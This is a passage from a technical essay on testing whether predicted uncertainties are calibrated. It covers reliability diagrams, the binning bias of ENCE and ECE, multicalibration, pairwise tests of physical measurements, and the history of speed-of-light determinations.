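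The other measures also failed to reveal faults. The miscalibration area, which compares the overall distribution of z-scores with a normal distribution, was close to zero for seven of the nine random forests, although their small uncertainties were too small and their large ones too large. The negative log-likelihood did not reveal the overstated uncertainties for electron removal, even when compared with a simulated reference. Rasmussen and colleagues preferred reliability diagrams, which plot actual errors against stated uncertainties for groups of cases.

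They also showed how much the choice of test set matters. They trained a network on the curve y = x³ with added noise, for x between −4 and 4. When they tested it in the same range, its uncertainties had a Spearman correlation of 0.05 with the errors, against an expected 0.27. When they tested the same model on cases from −6 to 6, a third of which lay outside the training range, the correlation rose to 0.65, as expected. A researcher can therefore obtain an impressive correlation by including cases that are obviously unlike the training data.

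*Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* advises researchers to replace the Spearman coefficient with AUSE, because in its experiments the coefficient converged to zero as the test set grew. The study used four artificial data sets with known distributions, two kinds of model and a real task, estimating depth from pairs of images. It found the quantile-based calibration error the most stable and easiest to interpret, with AUSE the next most stable. All the measures stabilized with about 1,000 test cases.

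Those Spearman figures are hard to accept. On one data set, the true standard deviation varied with the input between 0 and 0.4. The formula derived earlier gives a Pearson correlation of about 0.50 there, and the Spearman coefficient should also be clearly positive, but the paper reports 0.03 for the true distribution. The contradiction is plainer in the two-curve experiment, where an AUSE of 0.007 means that the uncertainties put the errors in almost perfect order. The Spearman coefficient must therefore be close to 1, but the reported value is −0.04. The most likely explanation is a calculation error, and without these figures there is little reason left to prefer AUSE to the Spearman coefficient.

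When all cases have the same true uncertainty, even the correct distribution gets an AUSE of about 0.59, because nothing indicates in advance which cases will have larger errors. In the depth experiment, adding noise to the images raised the average error from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels, but AUSE improved from 0.16 to 0.10 because the uncertainties ranked the errors better. The same AUSE value can therefore mean different things on different data sets, and the paper acknowledges that AUSE can show which of two models is better but not how good either is.

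### When the order is enough

Pernot objects to ranking tests mainly because small errors can come with large uncertainties even when those uncertainties are correct, so correlation coefficients reveal little about whether standard deviations are right. Some meteorologists reached similar conclusions earlier. Jewson (2004) argued in *Probabilistic forecasts of temperature* that the spread-skill correlation is not a useful measure of how much information the spread contains. *Probabilistic mesoscale forecast error prediction using short-range ensembles* rejects the assumption that errors depend linearly on spread, and calls the relation perfect when the ensemble's variance equals the variance of the errors at every level of spread, which is what consistency requires.

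Many users, though, care only about how the uncertainties rank. In active learning, a program chooses which cases to label next, often those with the highest uncertainty. A laboratory that can make only 100 new measurements needs to know which 100 molecules are the most uncertain, and doubling every uncertainty would not change the list. Similarly, a hospital whose doctors can review only 5% of the scans a program has processed needs to know which scans are the most uncertain. Pernot accepts that such uses need less calibration than predictions for individual molecules, and regards a steadily falling confidence curve as essential for them.

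Tests of calibration and ranking can favour different methods. *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* tested several methods on solubility and on redox potential, a measure of how readily a molecule gains electrons. Networks trained to predict a variance with each value were well calibrated by one measure, but did poorly on correlation measures for unfamiliar molecules. Methods based on the density of the training data around a molecule did relatively well on those correlation measures. No method did well on all four measures.

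Good calibration also doesn't always mean that uncertainties are useful. Judge and colleagues included a deliberately naive method that marks a five-pixel-wide border around the program's outline as uncertain, whatever the image contains. It often had the best expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and the share of correct pixels, because most mistakes occur near edges. On heart ultrasounds from an unfamiliar collection, its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for Judge and colleagues' own method. But its uncertainties had a correlation of only 0.15 with the Dice score, compared with 0.41 for their method. The correlations differed less on lung X-rays, where they were 0.81 and 0.83.

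Pernot is right that a correlation cannot test calibration, but ranking tests measure how well uncertainties rank the errors, which calibration does not cover. If two models make the same predictions with equally well calibrated uncertainties, the one whose uncertainties rank the errors better is more useful for choosing cases. A fair comparison requires the same test cases for both models and a simulated reference for each.

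Some decisions depend on the size of the uncertainties as well as their order. If a laboratory remeasures every molecule with a stated uncertainty above 0.1 electronvolts, instead of the 100 most uncertain ones, doubling the uncertainties lengthens the list. Size also matters in Bayesian optimisation, because it searches for the best candidates by weighing each predicted value against its uncertainty. Rasmussen and colleagues warn that a search guided by the overstated uncertainties for electron removal would select the most uncertain molecules too often.

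A correlation coefficient for the whole test set also doesn't show how well the uncertainties work at the extremes, which may be the only part a user needs. In the solubility experiment, the network trained on 10,000 molecules had correlations of −0.04 and −0.02, and for most molecules its uncertainties did not indicate how large the errors were. But the molecules with the very highest uncertainties did have larger errors, so someone who could check only a few predictions would have done better to start with those than to choose at random.

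## Testing calibration at each uncertainty level and for each kind of input

Dividing a test set into groups of similar cases and comparing errors with uncertainties within each group can reveal faults that cancel out over the whole set.

### The reliability diagram

To draw the reliability diagram that Levi and colleagues proposed for numerical predictions, one sorts the cases by stated uncertainty and cuts the list into bins, usually with equal numbers of cases. For each bin one calculates the root mean squared uncertainty, which they call the root mean variance (RMV), and the root mean squared error (RMSE):

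RMV = √mean(u²)

RMSE = √mean(E²)

Each bin becomes a point, with its RMV on the horizontal axis and its RMSE on the vertical axis. If the uncertainties are calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means the uncertainties in that bin are too small, and a point below it means they are too large.

The running example has two natural bins:

| Bin | RMV | RMSE, original | RMSE, groups exchanged |
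|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.98 |
| u = 3 | 3.00 | 2.98 | 1.00 |

The original points lie almost on the diagonal. After the exchange, one is far above it and the other far below.

The pattern of the points also suggests a remedy. If every RMSE is 1.4 times the RMV, multiplying all the uncertainties by 1.4 will correct them. If the points rise less steeply than the diagonal, the uncertainties vary more than the errors justify, as they did for the random forests that predicted solubility. If the points form a flat row, the uncertainties are unrelated to the size of the errors.

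Faults can still cancel within a bin. Walker, Reith-Braun and Hanebeck's *Weaknesses of the ANEES and New Calibration Measures for Multivariate Predictions* gives the example of two temperature estimates whose squared z-scores are 1/100 and 199/100. The average is exactly 1, although one stated variance is a hundred times too large and the other is about half what it should be. The paper also shows that bias can offset overstated uncertainty, as it does for the thermometer that reads one degree low, so the mean z-score in each bin is also worth checking.

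### Reducing the diagram to one number

Levi and colleagues summarise the diagram with the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE). For N bins,

ENCE = (1/N) × sum over bins of |RMV − RMSE| / RMV

This measure is the average relative gap between uncertainty and error across the bins. In the running example, it is 0.4% for the original uncertainties and 132% after the exchange. A bin adds at most 100% to the sum if its uncertainties are too large, but can add any amount if they are too small.

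The ENCE is modelled on the expected calibration error (ECE), which people use for answers that are right or wrong. For n answers, grouped into bins of similar confidence,

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / n) × |share correct − mean confidence|

where n_b is the number of answers in the bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 90%, of which 80% are correct, and 40 answers with an average confidence of 60%, of which 65% are correct. The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

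For questions with several possible answers, this ECE uses only the model's confidence in its top choice. Gruber and Buettner prove in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* that a model can have an ECE of zero while its full set of probabilities is far from calibrated. They point out that this matters in medicine, where doctors may need to act on a modest probability of an aggressive cancer even when another diagnosis is more likely.

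### Why a perfect model does not score zero

An ENCE of 5% may not indicate any miscalibration. Even when the uncertainties are exactly right, the RMSE of each bin falls a little above or below the RMV by chance. The ENCE takes the absolute values of these deviations, so they add up instead of cancelling.

For normal errors the size of the effect is easy to estimate. If M cases are divided into N bins, each bin has M/N cases, and its RMSE scatters around the correct value with a relative standard deviation of about √(N/2M). The average absolute deviation of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. A perfectly calibrated model should therefore have

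ENCE ≈ √(N / πM)

| Test cases | 10 bins | 20 bins | 36 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.0% | 11% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 5.6% | 8.0% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 4.8% |

The last figure agrees with a simulation in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (Pernot, 2023), where a perfectly calibrated model had an ENCE of 5% with 5,000 cases in 36 bins. With eight cases in two bins, such a model should have an ENCE of about 28%, so the 0.4% in the running example was luck.

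The number of bins has much less effect on the ENCE when uncertainties are badly calibrated. If every u is 25% too large, the RMSE is about 20% below the RMV in every bin, and the ENCE is close to 20% with either 10 or 36 bins. The number of bins therefore matters most for nearly calibrated models, which are the ones people most want to tell apart. Anyone comparing two ENCE values should check that both come from the same number of bins and cases.

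Pernot suggests calculating the ENCE for a range of bin counts N, plotting it against √N and extending the straight part of the plot back to √N = 0. The intercept estimates the miscalibration that remains once the effect of binning is removed. If the model is calibrated, the intercept's confidence interval should include zero. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) advises leaving out the smallest bin counts, where the plot often isn't straight, and keeping at least 30 cases in every bin.

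A network that predicted 13,885 atomization energies had a reported ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins. Pernot's intercept for the same predictions was 1.9%, with a standard uncertainty of 0.3 percentage points, so more than half of the reported figure came from the binning. For Palmer and colleagues' diffusion data, the ENCE was about 30% before recalibration, as expected from uncertainties √2 times too large. After recalibration, the intercept was 6%, much lower but still clearly above zero.

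The ECE has the same upward bias. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) derives it for a version that squares the gaps. If a perfectly calibrated model's confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and divided into K equal bins, the expected average squared gap for n answers is about K/(6n). With ten bins, the typical gap is 4 percentage points for 1,000 answers and 13 for 100.

Gruber and Buettner show that this bias shrinks as the test set grows and is worst for well-calibrated models. Because recalibration makes a model better calibrated, it also increases the bias in the model's score, which distorts before-and-after comparisons. In their experiments, the apparent benefit of recalibration depended strongly on test set size. A measure based on the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, gave stable results at every size.

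Wide bins cause the opposite error. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that they can hide gaps of opposite sign. Suppose half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 61% and are right 69% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 69% and are right 61% of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 65%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Using few bins therefore tends to hide miscalibration, and no number of bins avoids both this problem and the false signs of miscalibration that many bins tend to create.

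*V-ECE* (2026) fits a correction to the confidences on one part of the data, then measures on another part how much the correction would improve them. A badly fitted correction can only lower the estimated miscalibration, so this method may miss some miscalibration but does not mistake noise for it. That seems the better way to err when someone is about to adjust a model.

### How many cases a bin needs

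One can test each bin separately, with a confidence interval for its mean squared z-score, instead of averaging the gaps into one score. Pernot recommends at least 100 cases per bin for bootstrapped intervals. Even then, 95% intervals may cover the true value only 90% of the time. If the z-scores have heavy tails, it can take 1,000 cases per bin to reach 95%.

The range of results that chance allows also shows why small bins are of limited use. For a calibrated model with normal errors, the mean squared z-score of a bin has a 95% chance of falling in these ranges:

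| Cases in the bin | Range |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.56 to 1.57 |
| 100 | 0.74 to 1.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 to 1.09 |

A bin of 100 cases can reveal uncertainties that are half as large as they should be, but usually not ones that are off by 5%.

When there are many bins, some will fail by chance. With 100 bins and 95% intervals, about five intervals should miss the target even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Pernot therefore compares the share of bins that pass with 95%. This test requires many bins with many cases in each, so Pernot reserves it for test sets of more than 10,000 cases and sets the number of bins near the square root of the number of cases. A run of neighbouring bins that all fail in the same direction is stronger evidence of a fault than the same number of scattered failures.

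Isotonic regression, a common method of recalibration, fits a rising step function, so it gives many cases exactly the same u. The 13,885 atomization energies, for example, have only 138 different uncertainties. Bins of equal size then split tied cases arbitrarily, and the result depends on the order of the cases in the file. One can shuffle the file and repeat the test many times to see how much the order matters, or keep tied cases together and merge any group of fewer than 100 with a neighbouring group.

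### A benchmark of the measures themselves

The ENCE is one of many ways to score the uncertainties of numerical predictions. Wibbeke and colleagues tested 13 measures, including some that describe only accuracy or sharpness, to see which ones detect a fault. They trained an ensemble of five small neural networks on each of 16 real data sets, on subjects such as wine quality and the strength of concrete, and on each of 10 artificial ones without noise. They then ranked the data sets from best to worst by each measure.

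On the real data, the measures fell into two main groups. The first included the root mean squared error, sharpness, and scores of the whole predicted distribution such as the negative log-likelihood (NLL). The second included the ENCE and three measures based on coverage or quantiles. Rankings were largely consistent within each group but partly reversed between the two. The forest fires data set, for example, ranked among the best by the first group and worst by the second.

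Some of this disagreement was to be expected, because the first group of measures mostly rewards small errors and narrow distributions. The next experiment is more worrying for readers of recalibration papers. Wibbeke and colleagues applied four recalibration methods to the real data sets and scored the uncertainties before and after. In nearly every combination of method and data set, at least one measure improved and another got worse.

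Neither experiment could show which measure was right, because nobody knows the correct uncertainties for real data. The last one therefore started from simulated predictions that were calibrated by construction. Wibbeke and colleagues damaged these in four ways:

- They reduced every uncertainty by 10%.
- They multiplied the uncertainties by factors that ran from 0.9 to 1.1 across the data set.
- They multiplied every prediction by 0.9.
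- They distorted predictions and uncertainties together, in opposite directions.

A measure counted as detecting the damage if its value became at least 3% worse. The ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) did so in most cases, as did a measure similar to the ENCE that uses squared quantities. The NLL detected the faults that involved the predictions but was largely insensitive to changes in the uncertainties alone.

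However, the 3% rule gives the ENCE an advantage. With 1,000 cases and ten bins, a perfect model has an ENCE of about 5.6%, and reducing every uncertainty by 10% roughly doubles it. The same change raises the NLL of normally distributed errors by only 0.012, which is less than 1% of its value when u is 1, because most of the NLL comes from the unavoidable spread of the errors. Multiplying a noisy prediction by 0.9 also shrinks its noise, so some of the "damaged" predictions may have been more accurate, and the scores that improved may have been correct.

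Wibbeke and colleagues found the CWC the most stable measure but recommend the ENCE for general use. The CWC is the average width of the intervals, relative to the range of the data, with a penalty when coverage is too low. At their setting, the penalty multiplies the score by about 13 when 95% intervals cover only 90% of cases. The user has to choose the strength of that penalty. The CWC also assesses only one level of coverage and doesn't directly penalize coverage that is too high. The ENCE needs no such setting and can show local miscalibration.

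Pernot's objection to the ENCE is compatible with this recommendation. The ENCE can be a good way to compare two sets of uncertainties on the same cases even if a single ENCE value cannot show that a set is calibrated.

The benchmark gave consistent results only for data sets of at least 500 to 1,000 cases, with about ten bins. The measures detected the damage least often on its smallest data sets, which had 164 and 206 cases. Wibbeke and colleagues suggest about 100 cases per bin. They call this an educated guess, but it matches Pernot's advice. Even a perfect model has an ENCE of about 8% at 500 cases, so that many cases are enough to find gross faults but not to choose between two good models.

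### Forming the bins by an input feature

Sorting cases by stated uncertainty tests consistency. To test adaptivity, one sorts them by a feature of the input instead and does the same calculation in each bin. The ENCE formula also works for these bins, but Pernot again prefers z-scores.

We can use the running example to illustrate the earlier model that predicts the same uncertainty for every molecule. Every case now has u = 2.24, cases 1 to 4 are light molecules, and cases 5 to 8 are heavy ones.

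| Cases | RMV | RMSE | Mean squared z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 2.24 | 2.22 | 0.99 |
| Light molecules | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Heavy molecules | 2.24 | 2.98 | 1.78 |

The predicted uncertainties pass the tests of average calibration. The reliability diagram has a single point, almost exactly on the diagonal, and the ENCE is 0.6%. But the predicted uncertainty is more than twice as large as it should be for the light molecules and about 25% too small for the heavy ones. With only four cases in each group, chance could produce differences of this size, so a real test would need far more data.

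The atomization energies that provide that data come from QM9, a widely used collection of small organic molecules. The mean squared z-score of the 13,885 cases is 0.96, but the plot of z-scores against mass had already suggested a problem with the lighter molecules. To measure it, Pernot divided the cases into 100 bins of equal size, first by stated uncertainty, then by molecular mass, and then by the fraction of heteroatoms (atoms other than carbon and hydrogen). If the uncertainties were calibrated and the predictions unbiased, about 95% of the bins should pass each test.

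| Bins formed by | Bins with mean z-score compatible with 0 | Bins with mean squared z-score compatible with 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | 97% | 86% |
| Molecular mass | 88% | 60% |
| Heteroatom fraction | 80% | 62% |

Consistency is fair. Some of the shortfall from 95% to 86% may come from the test, since bootstrap intervals for bins of about 139 cases can be slightly too narrow, but that cannot explain the 60% and 62%. Below 120 daltons the mean squared z-score is around 0.5, so the uncertainties for these light molecules are about 1.4 times too large. Uncertainties are also too large for molecules with a heteroatom fraction below 0.1. The predictions also shift from slightly too low for molecules with few heteroatoms to slightly too high for those with many.

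A chemist who works mainly with light molecules would therefore distrust good predictions. The reliability diagram would not show this problem, because each level of stated uncertainty contains a mixture of molecules whose calibration errors largely cancel out.

The choice of feature determines which faults a test can find. The network's input is a molecule's structure, which has no natural order, so Pernot used mass and heteroatom fraction as substitutes. Both are easy to calculate and only weakly related to the stated uncertainty, so they can be used to test something that the reliability diagram does not. Sorting by the predicted value instead shows whether the uncertainties are calibrated over the whole range of predictions, but that value may be related to the error and so create misleading patterns.

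Pernot also tried random groups, which do not require choosing a feature, but abandoned them. A random group seldom matches the region where calibration is poor, and its failure does not help identify the cause. Grouping by feature also has a drawback, because testing more features makes it more likely that one will fail by chance. It is therefore best to choose features in advance and for a reason.

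### Why no test can reach the single case

Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, prove that testing calibration on ever narrower groups does not eventually extend to individual predictions.

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 50% chance of recovery, and 500 recover. Each outcome may have been as random as a coin toss, in which case every forecast was correct. Or some complex combination of each patient's features may have determined the outcome in advance, so that the correct forecast was always 0% or 100%. Because each patient appears only once, the records look the same in both cases if the combination is irregular enough.

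The proof makes this general for numerical outcomes, provided that exactly the same input practically never occurs twice. For any test and any model with some chance of passing it, the outcomes could follow a different distribution under which the model's predicted distributions are badly wrong for practically every input, yet the model passes at least as often. No training method can therefore guarantee individual calibration either, because the guarantee would itself serve as a test.

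One can test calibration for each kind of input by assuming that similar inputs have similar errors. This assumption is reasonable for many physical quantities but hard to verify. It also helps less as the number of features grows, because few cases are close to each other.

Zhao and colleagues propose a different solution, in which the model draws each patient's interval or quantile at random so that the forecast is too high or too low with the stated frequency. The forecasts are then not systematically too high or too low for any group, even one that nobody thought of. In an experiment on predicting crime rates, models trained this way had lower calibration errors on protected groups, although the training did not use those groups.

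The guarantee holds only on average over the model's own random draws, and it no longer holds if several forecasts for the same patient are averaged. A model can satisfy it without having seen any data, so Zhao and colleagues also require forecasts to be sharp. Because the guarantee relies on randomness in the forecast, it does little to help a patient who wants to know how far to trust a single forecast.

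It isn't clear what individual calibration would mean for a predicted molecular energy. The reference value and the network's prediction are both fixed, so the error for that molecule never changes. A standard deviation can only describe the errors of a group of similar molecules, and someone has to decide which molecules count as similar.

### Calibration over many overlapping groups

If single cases are out of reach and averages are too coarse, a natural compromise is to require calibration in a very large number of groups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call this multicalibration. For a stated probability c, they require

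|P(event | stated probability = c, case in G) − c| ≤ α

for every c and every group G in a chosen collection, where α is a small tolerance. (The definition allows exceptions for very small sets of cases.) The groups may overlap, and there may be a great many of them, such as every group that one can define by combining four recorded attributes.

Multicalibration grew out of a concern about discrimination. A bank might give every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the forecasts are calibrated for the community as a whole but unfair to its creditworthy members. Multicalibration rules this out if the available data can identify those members.

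An older patient at a particular clinic belongs to both the group of older patients and the clinic's group, and the two groups may need different corrections, so recalibrating each group separately would not work. The standard method searches for a group and a stated probability where the forecasts are off by more than α, shifts those forecasts, and repeats the search until no such cases remain. Every shift brings the forecasts closer to the true probabilities on average, so the process ends and does not make the forecasts less accurate.

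Jung, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation*, extend multicalibration to variances, which makes it similar to the tests of z-scores. In their example, a patient is told that a drug has a 95% probability of bringing their blood pressure to between 70 and 80. If this holds only on average over all patients, the drug might still raise the blood pressure of most people like this one. With multicalibration, it holds on average for each of the listed groups to which the patient belongs.

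Pooling cases can distort a test of variances in a way that it does not distort a test of probabilities. Suppose one kind of case always has the outcome 0 and another always has the outcome 1. Each kind has a variance of zero, but the outcomes of an equal mixture have a variance of 1/4, so even the correct variances would fail a test that pooled the two. Jung and colleagues therefore pool only cases with the same predicted mean and the same predicted variance. Within each pool, the predictions must be unbiased and the squared errors must average to the predicted variance. Pernot similarly checks both the mean and the mean square of the z-scores.

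The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million doubles that part of the requirement. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) cites recent proofs that, for a finite collection of groups, an error of ε takes about 1/ε³ cases, apart from slowly growing factors, so halving the error takes about eight times as many cases.

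Okoroafor also shows that checking someone else's model can be harder than building a multicalibrated one. The usual error measure is the largest total of calibration gaps, over all the stated probabilities, for any single group. A gap can go in either direction at each probability, so an exact search has to try every combination of directions. A model with 20 stated probabilities would need about a million searches through the groups. For some collections of groups, no efficient method can approximate the answer well, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. A stricter measure, which allows a different group at each stated probability, needs only 40 searches for the same model. A regulator could use the stricter measure instead, since a model that passes it also passes the usual one.

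Chance is a greater problem here than in a reliability diagram because the measure is the largest of many gaps. With 100 groups and ten bins there are 1,000 gaps, and the largest will typically exceed three standard errors even if every forecast probability is correct. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *ProbabilityBench*, using simulated cases whose exact probabilities they knew. In one task, a memo describes a paper submitted to a conference but omits some of the facts that decide whether it is accepted, and the design of the simulation determines the correct probability of acceptance. When they scored these correct probabilities as if a model had forecast them, the estimated multicalibration error was still above zero.

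Measuring the error before trying to remove it is also worthwhile, because the model may need little correction. In the experiments of *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), an ordinary model already had a low multicalibration error on one data set, and further correction improved it little, although it helped on the others. Correction also uses data that could have been used for training. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites benchmark tasks on which plain isotonic regression, which does not use group information, gave better multicalibration than setting data aside for a special correction step.

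## Testing uncertainties when the true answer is missing

Every test described so far needs a reference value for each prediction, and often nobody has one. A physicist who measures a constant more precisely than anyone before has no better value to compare the result with. A language model may answer more questions in an hour than a team of experts could check in a year.

Nobody can calculate a prediction's error without the true answer. The true uncertainty is also missing, even when all the answers are known, because one right or wrong answer is very little evidence of whether the model's confidence was appropriate. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) raise both problems in *Position*, a critique of uncertainty methods for language models, and ask who decides how uncertain a model should have been about a single question.

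We can test predicted uncertainties by comparing them with the errors in groups of similar cases, but only when we know the true answers, because without them there are no errors to compare. People have tried several substitutes, and each depends on an assumption about errors that the data alone cannot confirm.

### Later measurements

When the true value is unknown, researchers can wait for a better measurement and score the old ones against it. The speed of light is the best example because metrologists have used it to define the metre since 1983, which fixes its value at exactly 299,792.458 km/s. *Scientific Method, Statistical Method, Speed of Light* describes this as the extremely rare position of "knowing the answer". We can therefore treat the old experiments as predictions and calculate their z-scores. The values and standard uncertainties below come from *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac,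 2022), a study of how physicists settled on a wrong value and later abandoned it.

| Measurement | Value (km/s) | Stated u | Error E | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 | 6 | 18.5 | 3.1 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 | 15 | 21.5 | 1.4 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 | 10 | 21.5 | 2.1 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 | 14 | 16.5 | 1.2 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 | 9 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
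| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 | 2 | −3.5 | −1.8 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 | 0.25 | −0.2 | −1.0 |

The first four values are all too low. Their mean squared z-score is 4.4, so their uncertainties were about half as large as they should have been. The mean squared z-score for the last four is 1.0, but four cases are weak evidence.

Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff made this kind of comparison for the physical constants in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986). They found "a consistent bias towards underestimating the actual errors", and introduced a "surprise index" to measure how often later values show that an earlier uncertainty was too small. In their plot, light-speed measurements from 1875 to 1958 zigzag towards the modern value. The blog post *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) uses the plot to dispute the Particle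 Data Group's remark that the history of its values for particle properties is mostly a "dull progression" towards greater precision.

Some of the overconfidence comes from the way physicists combine results. Committees regularly review all the measurements of the constants and publish recommended values. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, plots the recommended values of the Planck constant since 1941. They converge, but several times the error bars of successive values do not overlap. When measurements disagree, reviewers usually discard the ones they trust least. The remaining measurements agree with each other, so the combined uncertainty is small, and it does not account for the possibility that reviewers discarded the wrong ones.

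Raymond Birge, who began these reviews, made such choices with mixed luck. In 1929 he had three good values for the speed of light, one about 95 km/s lower than the other two. He dropped it and adopted Michelson's value from the 1920s, 299,796 km/s, which was only 3.5 km/s too high. In 1942, impressed by how well the newer results agreed, he recommended 299,776 ± 4 km/s, which was four standard uncertainties too low.

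Physicists argued about this at a conference in 1970. Peter Bender wanted reviewers to give a probability to each explanation of why results disagreed, including the possibility that all the stated uncertainties were too small, and to average over the explanations. The published uncertainties would be wider and would include the true value more often. Barry Taylor called widening them "an admission of defeat". He thought the reviews existed to expose disagreements that might lead to new physics, and that wide error bars would hide them. He also thought the few people who needed the last digits knew the risks.

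On calibration, Bender was right. Taylor's uncertainties describe how large the error would be if no unknown fault remained in the selected data, which is useful to a physicist looking for faults. But Grégis points out that someone who tests drinking water for poison can't wait for later research to correct the result.

A later measurement can reliably test an earlier one only if it is much more accurate and doesn't share the earlier one's errors. Suppose someone in 1942 had used Birge's new recommended value for the speed of light to check Michelson's older value, which had a standard uncertainty of about 6 km/s. The two values differ by 20 km/s and their combined uncertainty is about 7 km/s, which gives a z-score of 2.8. This would have made Michelson's uncertainty look too small, even though his value was the more accurate of the two.

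### Measurements that test each other

One can test the uncertainties of two independent measurements of the same quantity without deciding which measurement is better, because the true value cancels out of their difference. The test uses z, the size of the difference divided by the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties. If the uncertainties are right and the errors are normally distributed, z should exceed 2 for about 5% of pairs.

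Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, applied this test to about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured at least five times. The medical data came from Cochrane reviews, which pool clinical trials, and the physics data from standard compilations. The data also included interlaboratory comparisons, in which many laboratories measured the same sample or standard without knowing the expected value or each other's results. Bailey compared every pair of measurements of each quantity and weighted the pairs so that each quantity counted in proportion to its number of measurements. Without the weighting, a quantity with 100 measurements (4,950 pairs) would have counted 110 times as much as one with ten measurements (45 pairs), rather than ten times as much.

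| Field | Quantities | Measurements | z above 2 | z above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 310 | 5,580 | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 864 | 8,469 | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 1,437 | 12,380 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 617 | 14,097 | 35% | 12% |
| Physical constants | 7 | 320 | 22% | 7.8% |
| Expected for normal errors | | | 4.6% | 0.00006% |

Physicists do not come out of this clearly ahead of medical researchers, and the most famous constants do worse than ordinary particle properties.

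Multiplying every uncertainty by a constant would not correct these figures. In particle physics 59% of pairs have a z below 1, not far from the 68% expected, so typical uncertainties are nearly right. But the tails follow Student's t-distributions with about two or three degrees of freedom, so large disagreements are much more common than a normal distribution predicts. Some of the extreme cases are blunders. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram when the true figure was about 31. Others come from faults that nobody could reasonably have suspected. Several half-lives measured at NIST disagreed with other laboratories' values for years, until someone found that a ring holding the samples in position had been slipping slowly for 35 years.

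Bailey attributes the heavy tails to the way researchers look for errors. They check whether their results are consistent by varying the conditions and comparing subsets of the data, and they search for a fault when something doesn't fit. These checks usually reveal large errors, but they miss an error that affects them all alike. Truly independent checks are hard to devise, so there are few of them, and a model with only a few checks reproduces the heavy tails. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, had noted that a laboratory often estimates its error from a series of its own observations under carefully controlled conditions. Careful control keeps the readings close together even when they are all wrong.

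The pair test assumes that both measurements concern the same quantity, which is doubtful in some of the medical data. The largest disagreement there, over how often two kinds of whooping cough vaccine cause fever, probably reflects differences in which children were studied and what doctors recorded as a fever. The test also assumes errors are independent. Shared errors make z too small, and Bailey found that physics results published close together in time agree better than those published far apart, so the real tails are probably even heavier than the table suggests.

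### Clocks set by each other

Metrologists tell a story about a retired sea captain in Zanzibar who fires a gun every day at noon. He sets his watch by the clock in the watchmaker's window, and the watchmaker sets his clocks by the captain's gun. The watch and the clock would pass any test that compared them with each other, even if both were an hour off.

Something similar happened with measurements of the speed of light. If we test the four results from 1935 to 1941 against their own weighted mean, the mean squared z-score is 0.04, after the usual correction for having fitted that mean. This makes the uncertainties look about five times too large, but they were really too small by a factor of two. Recalibrating them on this evidence would have made them ten times too small.

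In 1957, Birge counted eight earlier results, from six investigators using four different methods, that agreed about twice as well as their uncertainties implied. He attributed this to how investigators correct a new precision apparatus, which has many faults and at first gives results far from the accepted value. They look for the faults and remove them one by one until the result comes close to that value, then stop. Even if every correction is genuine, the faults that remain are the ones that happen to bring the result near the accepted value, so four unrelated methods can be wrong in the same direction.

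People who needed to know real distances exposed an error in the official speed of light. During the Second World War, British engineers guided bombers with a radar system called Oboe and found that the official speed gave distances that were consistently off. In the United States, Carl Aslakson compared distances from a similar system, Shoran, with ground surveys. After ruling out other faults, he calculated which speed of light would make them agree and got 299,792.4 km/s. Mary Jane Camplair's separate analysis for the Army Map Service gave 299,792.3 km/s.

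Isaac concludes that precision lets physicists escape such circles, since a sufficiently precise instrument makes a small mismatch impossible to ignore. I think this is only half the explanation, because the 1935 measurement was also the most precise of its day, and its precision helped start the circle. The radar engineers could also compare their measurements with distances that surveyors had measured on the ground without using the speed of light.

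Blind analysis is a more deliberate remedy, because investigators who can't see how close their result is to the accepted value can't use agreement as a reason to stop. When physicists at Fermilab measured the magnetism of the muon, an outsider changed the rate of the experiment's clock by a small, secret amount. Six groups analysed the data, each with its own additional hidden shift, and nobody removed the shifts until the analyses were final. Blinding doesn't remove errors that two experiments share because they use the same method.

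### Another model as the reference

A more elaborate model or simulation can quickly produce any number of reference values, but it is more likely to share errors with the model under test.

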